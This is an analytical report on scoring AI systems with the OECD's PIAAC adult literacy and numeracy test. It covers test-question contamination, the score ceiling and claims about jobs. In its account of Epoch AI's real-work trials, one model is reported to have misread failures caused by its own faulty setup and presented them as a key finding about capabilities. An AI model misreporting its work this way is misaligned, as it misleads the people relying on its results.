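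A second reply is that human tests are imperfect too. Hou and colleagues note that some laboratory tasks that reliably produce an effect across people are poor at telling individuals apart. People also answer inconsistently. Jung and colleagues gave 150 Americans both the original and reworded statements, to avoid holding models to a standard of consistency that people don't meet. The reply is fair, and it means a test shouldn't be dismissed just because a model sometimes contradicts itself. But researchers know roughly how imperfect PIAAC is for people. They can calculate the margin of error on a score and look up how closely scores go with wages. They have very little beyond the score itself for models.

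Fang and colleagues are more confident. They consider a human test suitable if its designers validated it, which includes trying it on a representative sample of the people it was meant for. That validation supports the human scores, but Fang and colleagues assumed measurement invariance when they scored the models with the pupils' curves. Their method would be more convincing if every study using it also reported whether the model's mistakes fell where the human curve predicts.

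A model's success rate on a kind of question can be compared with the human rate, as long as the questions are new to the model and it sees roughly what people see. Comparisons between models, or of results on the same questions over several years, are similarly well justified. Assigning a model a proficiency level also requires a pattern of right and wrong answers that a person at that level might plausibly have produced. The experts' literacy ratings come close to meeting this requirement up to Level 3, but their numeracy ratings don't meet it. There is currently no evidence for the strongest interpretation, that an AI at Level 3 can do whatever else a Level 3 adult can do. GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, but, as Sühr and colleagues recall, a judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI had made up.

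Another option is to report a profile instead of a single level. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes describing an AI system by a profile that includes how well its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can mislead it, without assuming that it has human traits. For PIAAC, the OECD could use a much simpler profile, with separate success rates for plain text, charts, photographs and tasks with several steps, each next to the adult figure. A minister would learn more from reading that a model answered nearly every question about a text but miscounted the bottles than from reading that it had reached Level 3.

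## How prior exposure to test questions distorts the scores

Comparing a model's success rate with adults' is fair only if both had to work out the answers. A language model's training data may include the test's questions, or something close to them, and outsiders usually can't check because developers rarely publish a full list of that data. How much this inflates a score, and what the score still means, depends on what the training data included.

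### From leaked answers to practice questions

The worst case is a model that trained on the exact questions together with their answers. Suppose that it could work out a share p of the questions unaided, and that it has memorised the answers to a share m, spread evenly over easy and hard questions. Its score is then:

score = p + m(1 − p)

Memorised answers inflate a strong model's score less than a weak one's, because they help only on questions the model would otherwise have missed. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions it could not answer unaided, and the same share of those it could. If it could answer half of the test unaided, it scores 65%, which is 15 points too high. If it could answer 95% unaided, it scores 96.5%, which is 1.5 points too high.

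Leaked answers therefore probably matter less to a leading model's total score on PIAAC now than they would have in 2021. They matter most on the few questions that such a model can't do, which are the ones researchers most want to know about. One of these, about counting packaged bottles, was in both cycles of the survey, according to the OECD's list of questions, so it has had more than ten years to leak. A model that had memorised the number of bottles would appear to have overcome a weakness it still had.

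A model may also have read a paraphrase, a translation or a discussion of a question, which can help nearly as much as the original. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a fairly small model trained on reworded benchmark questions scored about as well as GPT-4. Reading only the passage that a question is based on helps much less. Many of PIAAC's reading passages come from real documents, and a model may well have read some of them without seeing the OECD's questions. It would have a slight advantage, but it would still have to find the answer.

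Deliberate training on similar questions is different, because the model does solve the questions on the test. If a developer trains it on ten thousand invented expense claims and it then gets PIAAC's mileage question right, it has shown that it can handle expense claims, but we can no longer infer that it can handle other everyday arithmetic. This is overfitting to the test, and it can happen even if no questions have leaked.

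### A year and a million dollars

In its expert studies, the OECD explicitly allowed the imaginary team to spend its year and $1 million on this kind of practice. The experts thought the resulting systems could have solved most of the literacy questions one at a time but would have had no practical use.

According to the experts, the proposal to combine specialised tools for the numeracy test was feasible with enough training data, but the resulting system would be limited to PIAAC and "brittle" if the tasks changed slightly. A high score would therefore have mainly reflected the team's preparation rather than AI's numeracy.

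I think the allowance of a year and a million dollars still makes sense for finding out which specific tasks a determined employer could automate. A company that wants to automate its expense claims can spend that much time and money, and it has thousands of old claims to train on. It doesn't need a system that can also read a bus timetable. But the OECD also used the experts' ratings to place AI at an adult proficiency level, which implies a general skill.

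The experts later suggested replacing the $1 million with the budget of a major commercial AI project. That would have been more realistic, but it would also have paid for far more practice questions. A stricter rule would be to rate or test a general model as it is, and to report separately any result obtained after special preparation. The difference would show how much the preparation contributed.

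### How the OECD protects PIAAC's questions

The OECD has published only some of PIAAC's questions. *Literacy Sample Items* contains two literacy questions from the survey, and *Numeracy Sample Items* does the same for numeracy. For the second cycle, *PIAAC released items* has screenshots and interactive versions of questions from all three domains, with the correct answers and explanations of how to solve them. A model trained on this page would have seen the answers and explanations, so these questions shouldn't count towards a model's score. They are still useful for other things, such as working out how to turn a screen into a prompt.

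The remaining questions are confidential. The full documentation of the survey's log files, which record what respondents did on screen, describes unreleased questions, so researchers have to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement to see it, according to the OECD's *PIAAC Data and Tools*. But anyone can download the adults' individual results for most countries, along with tables showing how people answered each question. An outsider can therefore look up how many adults got a question right without being able to read it.

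The OECD has good reason for this secrecy because it reuses questions. About 60% of the first cycle's literacy and numeracy questions came from PIAAC's two predecessors, and some of the literacy questions date from the 1990s. In the second cycle, 28 of the 80 literacy questions and 32 of the 80 numeracy questions came from the first. If two surveys had no questions in common, a lower average could mean that people read less well or that the new questions were harder. Repeated questions, known as link items, let researchers tell which, because their difficulty is already known. *Item and Test Security*, a guide to computer-based testing, says that content particularly needs protection in high-stakes exams and in tests that use link items.

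A leaked link item can't be fully replaced, because a new question would have no ten-year history. The OECD would have to drop it and measure the trend with fewer questions. If chance differences between questions were the main source of error, cutting the literacy link items from 28 to 14 would increase the error in the trend by about 40%, because this kind of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

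A leak can make a question unreliable for testing AI long before it affects the survey. If someone posted a PIAAC question on an obscure website, hardly anyone in the next national sample would see it, but any developer that collected text from that website might train its next model on it.

PISA has similar rules. The first draft of the OECD's *PISA 2029 Technical Standards* forbids national organisers from showing schools or students any test questions beforehand, except those the OECD has released. The released questions are easy to find, and those that Haller and colleagues used for PISA-Bench were more than a decade old when the models answered them. Anyone can inspect these questions, find mistakes and repeat the study, which nobody can do with PIAAC's unreleased questions. But any recent model could have been trained on the PISA questions and their official solutions.

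### Searching the training data

The most direct way to detect contamination is to look for the questions in the training data. The researcher converts a question to lowercase, removes the punctuation, and splits it into overlapping strings of, say, 13 words, so a 40-word question gives 28 strings. The researcher then searches the training data for each string and marks the question as contaminated if any of them appears there. After checking every question, the researcher compares the model's score on all the questions with its score on the uncontaminated ones.

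OpenAI searched GPT-3's training data for benchmark questions and rescored the model without the questions the search marked, as Brown, Mann and colleagues describe in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). On most benchmarks, the score hardly changed. On three reading tests, the search marked more than 90% of the questions, but in the sample of matches the researchers checked, the training data contained only the reading passages, without the questions or answers. A search of this kind could easily raise the same false alarm for PIAAC's literacy test.

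A search for matching 13-word strings can also miss real contamination. Changing one word in every 13 is enough to avoid a match, and so is translating the question. The search can't find questions whose content is in a picture, as in much of the numeracy test. Searching for PIAAC questions is also difficult because the OECD has the questions, the companies have the training data, and neither wants to share what it has. To avoid sharing the questions themselves, the OECD could convert each string of words into a code that a company could match against its own data but couldn't easily turn back into text.

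Researchers who don't have a model's training data can test for memorisation by removing something essential from each question and checking whether the model still answers correctly. Haller and colleagues removed the images from PISA-Bench. Averaged over six languages, the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fell from 60.0% to 34.8%, and its predecessor's fell from 56.6% to 35.3%. They concluded that the models had not memorised the questions.

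The result rules out wholesale memorisation, but some memorisation is still possible. If every question had four options, the newer model scored about ten points above the 25% expected from blind guessing. It may have used common sense to eliminate silly options. If the whole excess came from memorisation, the model had memorised the answers to about 13% of the questions, and the formula above would put its real success rate with the images at 54% instead of 60%. Haller and colleagues also ran this check only on two models with seven billion parameters. Larger models tend to memorise more, so we can infer little from it about GPT-4o.

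### New questions and changed numbers

Another method is to test the same model on the old questions and on new ones written to be as similar as possible. If the model does much better on the old set, its training data may have included those questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) used this method in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic, and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no difference.

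Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a chart-reading test designed for adults. With the long prompt, it scored only 0.7 points higher on the original charts than on the ones Das and colleagues had redrawn with new data. Remembered answers therefore probably explain very little of its high score.

If new questions are harder than the old ones, a drop in scores can be mistaken for the effect of prior exposure. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt two image-recognition benchmarks in 2019, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on one and by 3 to 15 on the other. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The models that had done best on the old images led by even more on the new ones. One would expect their lead to shrink if they had been overfitted to the old test.

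Changing only the numbers in a question keeps the two versions more alike. In PIAAC's mileage question, a researcher could change the distance and the rate per mile and work out the new answer. A model that can do the calculation should get both versions right. One that has memorised the original may give the old answer to the new question, which is much stronger evidence of prior exposure than an ordinary mistake. A researcher can also keep the numbers and change the names, the order of the sentences or the order of the options.

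The largest drop I know of from this method in 2025 comes from *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025), which used problems from a difficult American mathematics competition for undergraduates. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9% of the original problems but only about 22% of the versions with changed variables and constants. The other 18 models also did worse on the changed versions, though for eight of them the margins of error overlapped. Competition problems have had far more exposure than PIAAC's unreleased questions, because people publish and discuss their solutions for decades. The changed numbers may also have made some problems more awkward to solve.

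These gaps range from almost nothing to about 20 points, so researchers can't subtract a standard correction from a model's score. All the gaps come from models that are now old. No one appears to have published an estimate for PIAAC.

### Estimating inflation on PIAAC

The second cycle would make such an estimate fairly easy, because it mixes old and new questions and the OECD has placed both on the same scale. The reused questions have been in circulation since at least 2011, and the new ones only since the early 2020s. If the old questions have leaked and the new ones haven't, a model should do better on the old ones than on new ones of similar difficulty.

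The table compares a hypothetical model with an adult who scores 300 in literacy. The adult's expected results come from the difficulty scores of all 80 questions and the earlier curve, which has a slope of 0.035.

| Literacy questions | Adult at 300 | Hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| 28 reused from the first cycle | 20 right (71%) | 24 right (86%) |
| 52 new in the second cycle | 39 right (75%) | 39 right (75%) |

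The model scored 11 points higher on the reused questions than on the new ones, but this gap understates the inflation because the reused questions are slightly harder. An adult who gets 75% of the new questions right, as the model did, should get only 71% of the reused ones. The model got 86%, so the estimated inflation is about 14 points. It should have missed eight of the reused questions but missed only four, which is what would happen if it had memorised the answers to half of the reused questions.

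The model's level depends on whether it is scored on new or reused questions. It would score about 300 on the new questions alone, in the middle of Level 3, and about 331 on the reused questions alone, just inside Level 4. All 80 questions together would give about 311, which is still Level 3 but overstates the model's ability by about ten points.

The evidence for a leak would be weaker than it looks. With so few questions, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the model had seen none of them. The comparison also assumes that questions that are harder for people are harder for the model, and the reused questions might suit models for some reason other than a leak. The number of sources that a reader has to combine does not seem to explain the gap, since about a third of the questions in each group use more than one. A better check would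 be to give the same questions to a model whose public training data don't contain them. If that model showed the same gap, a leak would not be the explanation.

### What protection costs

Writing tests specifically for AI, as Sühr and colleagues recommend, would not by itself prevent contamination. They list contamination among the weaknesses of existing AI benchmarks, and the questions in a new benchmark would leak in the same ways unless someone protected them.

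The obvious protection is to keep the questions secret, which is hard because most leading models run on their developers' computers, and testing these models sends the questions to the companies. The OECD could require a contract that forbids a company to store the questions or train on them, though it would have trouble checking that the company complied. It could avoid this risk by running downloadable models on its own machines, but those are usually not the strongest models.

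A public body, most obviously the OECD, could run the tests for everyone. This would limit the number of people who handle the questions, and companies could no longer publish only their best results. But PIAAC runs about once every ten years, and new models appear every few months. Testing them all would expose the same questions to the same few companies dozens of times before the next survey.

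New questions avoid most of this distortion, but someone has to try each one on enough adults to find out how hard it is. With the curve used above, about 400 answers would estimate a question's difficulty to within roughly three points on PIAAC's scale, ignoring the uncertainty about the adults' own abilities. If each adult answered 20 questions, a set of 50 would need about 1,000 adults. That is a small survey by the OECD's standards, but repeating it for every generation of models would be expensive. Changing the numbers in existing questions is much cheaper, though someone still has to check a sample of the new versions on people.

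Secret questions also make it harder to find mistakes. On the chart tests, outsiders can trace a lost mark to an answer that wasn't among the options, or to a change in the prompt. If the OECD published only a score on secret questions, outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had misread a text, the researchers had converted the screen badly, or the official answer was wrong. Companies could also easily dismiss a bad result.

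The OECD could reduce this loss by letting some independent researchers see the questions under the kind of confidentiality agreement it already uses for the log files. It could also run its whole procedure on the released questions and publish every prompt, answer and mark. Those scores would be useless as a measure of ability, since the answers are online, but outsiders could check every part of the method except the unreleased questions.

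## What the scale shows once AI answers nearly every question

A leading model that took PIAAC today would probably get nearly everything right. The scale places test-takers by where they start to fail, so there would be little evidence for where to place a model that hardly ever fails. The experts in the OECD's follow-up study expected AI to perform this well by 2026.

### The forecasts for 2026

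Three of the computer scientists in the 2016 pilot, Ernest Davis, Ken Forbus and Art Graesser, also rated what AI could do ten years later. According to the OECD, they expected it to answer 91% of Level 3 literacy questions and 80% of the harder ones, and in numeracy 86% at Level 3 but only 40% at Level 4 and above. These three had been the panel's most sceptical members on numeracy, and their 40% for 2026 was well below the roughly 75% the full panel gave the AI of 2016 on the same questions. There were only about six of these questions, though, and two of the three votes were enough to decide the forecast for each.

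The later panels were much more optimistic. All 11 experts in the follow-up rated every literacy and numeracy question for 2026, and a majority expected AI to solve each one. The four specialists in mathematical reasoning gave a single rating for the whole numeracy test in five years' time, which was also 100%. (They gave it in September 2022, which would make it a forecast for 2027, but the OECD reports it as one for 2026.) The OECD thought the shorter forecasts were more likely to be accurate. Experts had said that they often predict three to five years ahead in grant applications, so they are more used to forecasting over that period.

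The sceptics' 40% now looks far too low, because current models can do mathematics much harder than anything in PIAAC. The later panels were closer. It is less certain that AI can solve every question, since miscounting the objects in one picture would prove those panels wrong, and nobody has published a direct test. The evidence comes from questions about charts, where two recent models got more than 90% right, and from school tests.

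The most recent study to use a school test, *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (Takami, Tateisi and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 models the 44 published questions from a 2022 Japanese national assessment that about 900,000 ninth-graders had taken. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered ten of the 11 multiple-choice questions in science, three of the four in mathematics and four of the five in Japanese. On the ten open mathematics questions, human markers gave it 85%, compared with 53% for the pupils. The samples are tiny, stronger models have appeared since, and the questions are for 15-year-olds, so this study can't confirm or refute the forecasts either. It does suggest that "nearly every question" is a safer description than "every question".

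### Why a perfect score has no level

In the model behind PIAAC, a higher ability raises the chance of a correct answer on every question. No ability estimate therefore fits a perfect score best, because a higher one always fits slightly better.

The same problem appears in the formula for the information in an answer, a²P(1 − P). As P, the chance of a correct answer, approaches 1, the last factor approaches zero, so a correct answer that was almost certain provides almost no information.

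Suppose a test has twelve questions at 350 points, which is roughly what the hardest part of the first cycle's literacy test looked like. By the 67% rule, the point where a test-taker has an even chance is about 330. With a slope of 0.035, the model gives these results:

| Ability | Expected errors out of 12 | Chance of a perfect score | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 4.0 | 1% | 18 points |
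| 400 | 0.9 | 37% | 31 points |
| 450 | 0.2 | 84% | 69 points |
| 550 | 0.005 | 99.5% | about 390 points |

The published scale stops at 500, but the statistical model behind it sets no upper limit on ability. Test-takers at 450 and 550 are as far apart as the middle of Level 2 and the middle of Level 4, yet both will most likely get every question right. We would need about 200 questions this easy to tell them apart, and even then we would expect only three errors from the weaker one.

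A perfect score sets a lower limit on a model's ability but no upper limit. Someone with an ability below about 366 would get all twelve questions right less than one time in 20, so we can be fairly confident that a model with a perfect score is above 366.

Changing the statistical model doesn't help distinguish between test-takers who answer everything correctly. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, tried a model whose scale has a fixed top, meaning mastery of every task in the domain. In a simulation, Choi raised the test-takers' ability until about a quarter of them answered everything correctly. Under both the new model and the standard one, the number of different ability estimates among the top fifth fell from nearly 370 to about 43, because people with identical answers get identical estimates. When Choi reanalysed answers from the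 LSAT, the American law school admission test, a perfect score came out as 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

Researchers can still assign a scale score to a model that answers every question correctly, but that score depends on their own assumptions. When Haller and colleagues converted some of their PISA results to the official scale, they capped ability at a value corresponding to about 800 points, compared with national averages of around 500. GPT-4o got every available reading question right in English and so received 800. Google's much smaller Gemma 3 12B also received 800, although it answered only 58% of the full English set correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. A higher cap would have raised both scores without any change in the answers. Haller and colleagues warn against reading these figures as proof that models match students.

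For people, PIAAC avoids the problem by using background information such as education. An AI system has no such background, and pulling its score towards the human average would make the score less accurate. In Choi's simulation of strong test-takers who answered the whole pool of questions, the percentage correct was a better estimate of their true success rate than the estimate from either statistical model. For an AI system near the ceiling, the OECD would do better to report "98% of the questions" than a proficiency level.

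### The scale stops where people do

PIAAC's scale covers a small range of ability because adults' abilities don't vary much. In the second cycle, the average across the participating OECD countries and economies was 260 points in literacy and 263 in numeracy, according to ACS, Slovenia's institute for adult education. Finland had the highest averages, at 296 and 294. These figures also change slowly. The OECD found that the spread of literacy skills across 19 countries and economies changed only marginally between the 1990s and the 2010s.

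AI improved much faster in mathematics. In 2023, the OECD found that GPT-4 still did worse than 15-year-olds on PISA questions. In 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to settle for decades. Most of this progress was above the top of PIAAC's numeracy scale, so the test could not measure it. A minister who saw AI's score climb to 98% and stay there might wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

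*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a test's power to separate leading systems comes mostly from its hardest questions, those near the limit of what the systems can do. PIAAC has very few of these. The exception is the second cycle's numeracy question about graphing pilots' salaries, at 496 points, which in theory would do more to separate leading systems than all twelve questions in the example. With the same slope, a test-taker at 450 would have a 29% chance of answering it correctly, and one at 550 a 93% chance. But adults may find the question hard because they have forgotten what they learned about graphs at school, whereas a language model has been trained on a great many textbooks, so a correct answer wouldn't show that the model belongs near 500.

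The OECD couldn't fix this by adding harder questions to the same scale, because it would still need adults' answers to place them. Even an adult at the bottom of Level 5 would answer a 600-point question correctly less than once in a thousand attempts, so a survey would collect too few correct answers to show whether the question belonged at 600 or 700. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators define their levels in words instead, and no system has yet reached the upper levels.

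### What the last errors mean

Near the ceiling, a single mistake greatly changes the estimate of a model's ability. If a model answers all twelve questions in the example correctly, the best estimate of its ability has no finite value. With one mistake the estimate is 398 points, and with two it is 376, the border between Levels 4 and 5. It therefore matters a great deal whether these mistakes are the model's own.

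Some of the model's few remaining errors will probably come from misreading pictures, such as the packaged bottles or a pile of dice seen from above. Such a mistake is weak evidence of whether the model can do harder arithmetic, but the formula still lowers its numeracy estimate.

Other errors come from the marking. Takami and colleagues had two people and GPT-4o mark the same open-ended maths answers. The human markers gave GPT-5 85%, while GPT-4o gave it 60%. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 55%, but GPT-4o gave it 80%. The two human markers also disagreed on three of GPT-5's ten answers. PIAAC's tapped and highlighted answers would avoid most of these errors.

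The official answer can also be wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such cases among about 21,000 benchmark questions that they had put to 114 models. They used a version of the formula with an upper limit, d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, c allows for guessing. The new term, d, is the chance that even a model of unlimited ability would give the official answer. For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the official answer is wrong, stronger models will give it less often than weak ones. Land and Bikel therefore fitted each question twice, with d set to 1 and then to 0, and flagged the questions that fit better with d at 0.

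Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong official answer, according to another AI model that combined the opinions of several strong models. The figure is only as reliable as those models, but some cases are clear. One official answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. In another question, both options gave the same correct angle, 37 degrees, and differed only in how they set out the working, so a model could be marked wrong without making a mistake.

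A perfect score is also slightly suspicious when a test contains a few wrong official answers, because an honest test-taker should lose marks on them. Land and Bikel found that one model built to rate other models' answers agreed with 78% of a benchmark's wrong official answers, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark's questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

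PIAAC probably has fewer such mistakes than these benchmarks, many of which used mechanical rules to decide what counted as correct. Thousands of adults have answered its questions, and any question that good readers missed more often than weak readers did would have stood out. But that check only works up to the level of the best adult readers, so it could have missed a second defensible answer that almost nobody notices. Before the OECD counts a leading model's last few errors against it, someone should read the model's explanations and decide whether the question or the model was wrong.

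### What a full score can still tell us

When AI passed Level 3 may matter much more to a government than whether a model scores 450 or 550, because about 90% of adults are at or below Level 3 in literacy. A score at the ceiling is still useful because it shows that AI has passed every human threshold on the test.

A test can keep ranking models long after they have overtaken the average person. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest scores anyone has observed. If someone had given PIAAC to models every year, the results could therefore have shown when models overtook adults at each proficiency level. Nobody seems to have done so, but part of that record is recoverable. Many older models are still available to download, and the OECD could run them on its own machines in order of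 release. This would show when downloadable models passed each level.

Repeating a test can also distinguish models with the same average score. Suppose two models each answer 50 questions 100 times and are right 98% of the time. The first always misses the same question and gets the rest right. The second has a 2% chance of missing each question on each attempt, so it answers only about seven of the 50 correctly all 100 times. An employer can avoid giving the first model the kind of task it fails, but has to check everything the second one does. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental abilities, reports how many questions each model gets fully right on average across repeated runs, partly as a warning sign of an approaching ceiling. Such figures measure consistency on the questions asked, so they can't replace the missing evidence about harder ones.

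Some of that evidence may be in how a model reaches its correct answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions, and used its judgments to predict how newer models would do on harder questions. For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the squared error of these predictions was less than a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one.

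However, in mathematics and science the method did no better than that simple assumption in four of the ten periods tested. One of its failures was to underestimate the first models that reasoned at length before answering, in early 2025, when a government would most have wanted a warning. Its predictions in science and coding were also much less accurate without the models' reasoning, which companies often hide. And it could only compare models with each other, not with adults, because PIAAC recorded adults' taps and answers but not their thinking.

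## From a proficiency level to claims about jobs and workers

In its 2023 report on the expert ratings, the OECD used AI's proficiency level to estimate how many adults AI could outperform and how many workers it could affect. It concluded that 59% of the workforce reads at work every day with a proficiency no better than that of computers. The expert ratings are evidence about AI's reading, but the 59% figure also depends on assumptions they can't support, about what workers read, what else they do and what employers decide.

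### Does AI outperform 90% of adults?

The OECD reported, under a heading about AI outperforming "large shares of the population", that AI read about as well as adults at Level 3 and that 90% of adults were at or below that level. Only 54% of adults are below Level 3 and 35% are at it, so the 90% figure is not the share of adults that AI outperforms, although a reader could easily take it that way.

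The share of adults that AI outperforms depends on where in Level 3 AI belongs. If adults' scores roughly follow a bell curve, an AI in the middle of the level, at about 301 points, would outperform about 76% of them. AI's overall rating of 80% supports a higher figure, because it lies between the 67% that the OECD expected of an adult at Level 3 and the 86% it expected of one at Level 4. An adult who scores about 320, near the top of Level 3, would match that 80%, and about 87% of adults score lower.

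The 90% figure is roughly right by total score, though most of AI's lead over a typical Level 3 adult came from a few very hard questions. It probably understates current models' test performance, but the claims about workers need evidence beyond test scores.

### How the OECD reached 59% of workers

PIAAC's interviewers ask people how often they read and calculate at work, so the OECD could combine each worker's answers with their score. The table gives the average shares of all workers across 39 countries and economies. The bottom row is the remainder after subtracting the OECD's other figures.

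| Workers who use the skill daily | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 50% |
| Below Level 3 | 32% | 27% |
| At Level 3 | 27% | 17% |
| Above Level 3 | 11% | 6% |

For literacy, the OECD added the 32% and the 27% to get 59%. For numeracy, the experts had put AI between Level 2 and Level 3, so the OECD gave a range. AI could affect the numeracy tasks of 27% of workers if it is only as good as adults at Level 2, and of 44% if it is as good as adults at Level 3.

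Nearly half of the 59% are workers at the same level as AI. If the OECD had counted only workers below that level, the headline figure would have been 32%.

The calculation also adds less to the adult figures than it seems to. In the whole adult population, 57% are at or below Level 2 in numeracy and 88% are at or below Level 3. Multiplying these by the 50% of workers who use numeracy daily gives 29% and 44%, almost exactly the OECD's range. The same multiplication for literacy gives 62%, close to the OECD's 59%. The OECD therefore learned little more from the survey about these people's work than whether they read or calculate every day.

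This limits how far the estimate can rise. If AI now performs above the top of the scale, every worker who uses the skill daily counts as affected, which is 70% of workers for literacy and 50% for numeracy. AI's progress in reading since 2021 would then have raised the literacy figure by 11 percentage points, and further progress could not raise it.

### A worker's score and the difficulty of the work

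The OECD sorted people by how well they read, not by the tasks an employer might give to AI. The 59% therefore leaves out a Level 4 lawyer who spends the morning answering routine emails, although AI could draft most of the replies. It also includes a Level 2 machine operator even if the job involves making sense of a badly written safety manual.

The OECD recognized this problem, writing that AI is more likely to affect workers with easier tasks, regardless of their proficiency. It also found that easy tasks are common. On an average day, 52% of workers read memos or mail and 37% read directions or instructions, while only 8% read professional journals. Between 26% and 38% do each of several simple kinds of arithmetic, such as working out costs or percentages, and 3% use advanced mathematics or statistics. This suggests the 59% could be too low, because many strong readers spend part of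 their day on work that doesn't require strong reading skills.

But a document's type is only a rough guide to how hard the reading is. As with PIAAC's questions, the difficulty depends largely on what the reader needs from the text. One person may read a memo to find the date of a meeting, and another to judge whether a supplier is about to pull out of a contract. "Daily" also covers both a nurse who glances at a chart and a proofreader who reads for eight hours.

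It may be more useful to divide the work by what the reader has to do with the text, which doesn't require a proficiency level. In 2021, experts expected AI to answer 94% of the PIAAC questions that required finding information, 71% of those that required connecting parts of a text and 44% of those that required evaluating it. The average adult's chances were 57%, 43% and 37%. AI's expected lead was therefore 37 points at finding information but only seven points at evaluating it. Someone hired to look things up had more reason to worry about AI than someone hired to judge whether a report was credible, even if both read at Level 3. These ratings are old, and AI has probably improved most since then on the tasks where it was weakest.

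### Jobs that combine several skills

Hardly any workers use only reading in their jobs. The OECD looked at how workers combine literacy with eight other skills: writing, digital skills, problem solving, learning at work, influencing people, co-operating, organising and physical work. It found that 36% of all workers use literacy daily with at least five of these skills, and under 1% use it with none of them. For numeracy, 29% combine it with at least five, and under 1% use it alone.

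The OECD argued that a broad mix of skills protects a worker, since AI is less likely to reproduce all of them. This is true of a system that can only read, which would make almost no one redundant even if it scored perfectly on the literacy test. The OECD was more concerned about the 20% of workers who combine literacy with no more than three other skills.

I would put less weight on the number of skills than the OECD did, though, because it counts most of the eight as used if a worker does just one related activity daily. An office worker who sends emails, fills in forms, learns from colleagues and advises customers counts as using digital skills, writing, learning and influencing. One language model can now help with several of these, whereas in 2021 each might have needed a separate system. A care worker who lifts patients and calms their relatives may use fewer of the listed skills and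 still be harder to replace. The OECD has since built broader scales, which it uses to compare AI with the demands of whole occupations.

### What a score predicts about a person

Adults with higher PIAAC scores tend to earn more and are more likely to have a job. The test doesn't have them do their jobs, so the score must reflect something they also use at work, and part of that is the skill itself. The OECD cites Hanushek and colleagues (2017), who found in first-cycle data that literacy and numeracy pay off more in countries whose economies have grown fast. This fits the idea that such skills help people adapt to change.

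The OECD points out that adults reach high levels of literacy and numeracy only through long and difficult learning, so those who do probably also have attitudes that help them learn other things, including interpersonal and manual skills. An employer who hires a strong reader gets those attitudes too. A language model also goes through long training, but success in it is no evidence that the model will stay calm with an angry customer or pick up a new routine by watching a colleague.

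To find a similar link for machines, researchers would have to give many models both PIAAC and a broad sample of real work, then check whether the models with higher scores did the work better. Nobody seems to have done this. It would also be difficult now, because the leading models would probably have nearly the same scores. A few studies have instead had models do work tasks and compared the results with other benchmarks.

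### AI on real work

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own office, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same background information as a new employee, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

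*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output counted towards that figure if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. It could read its own results but did not trace the failures to its setup.

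A result of 65% would be respectable on PIAAC, where a wrong answer to one question doesn't affect the others. But a piece of work has to meet all its requirements. If a task has ten and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time, it will meet all ten only 35% of the time, and the rest of the time someone has to find the fault and fix it. The effect on employment may therefore be small for a long while and then grow quickly. Epoch had to drop one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

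A month later, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch's standard for employees, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. This comparison covers only one pair of models and one employer, but PIAAC scores would have to predict the results of comparisons like it to support claims about jobs.

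Even tests made of job tasks have been poor predictors of AI's economic effects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, while the economic effects of AI stayed muted. Epoch's explanation is that benchmark tasks must be tidy and have a clear end to be graded quickly, while much real work is neither tidy nor clearly finished. PIAAC's questions are even tidier, since each comes with its text already chosen.

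The Remote Labor Index avoids this by using 240 whole freelance projects, which took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects (Jones, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, 2025). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Fable 5 had a larger budget per project than its rivals and completed only 218 of the 240, but counting the other 22 as failures would lower its score only to 14.6%, well ahead of the next model's 8.3%. Stronger models have appeared since.

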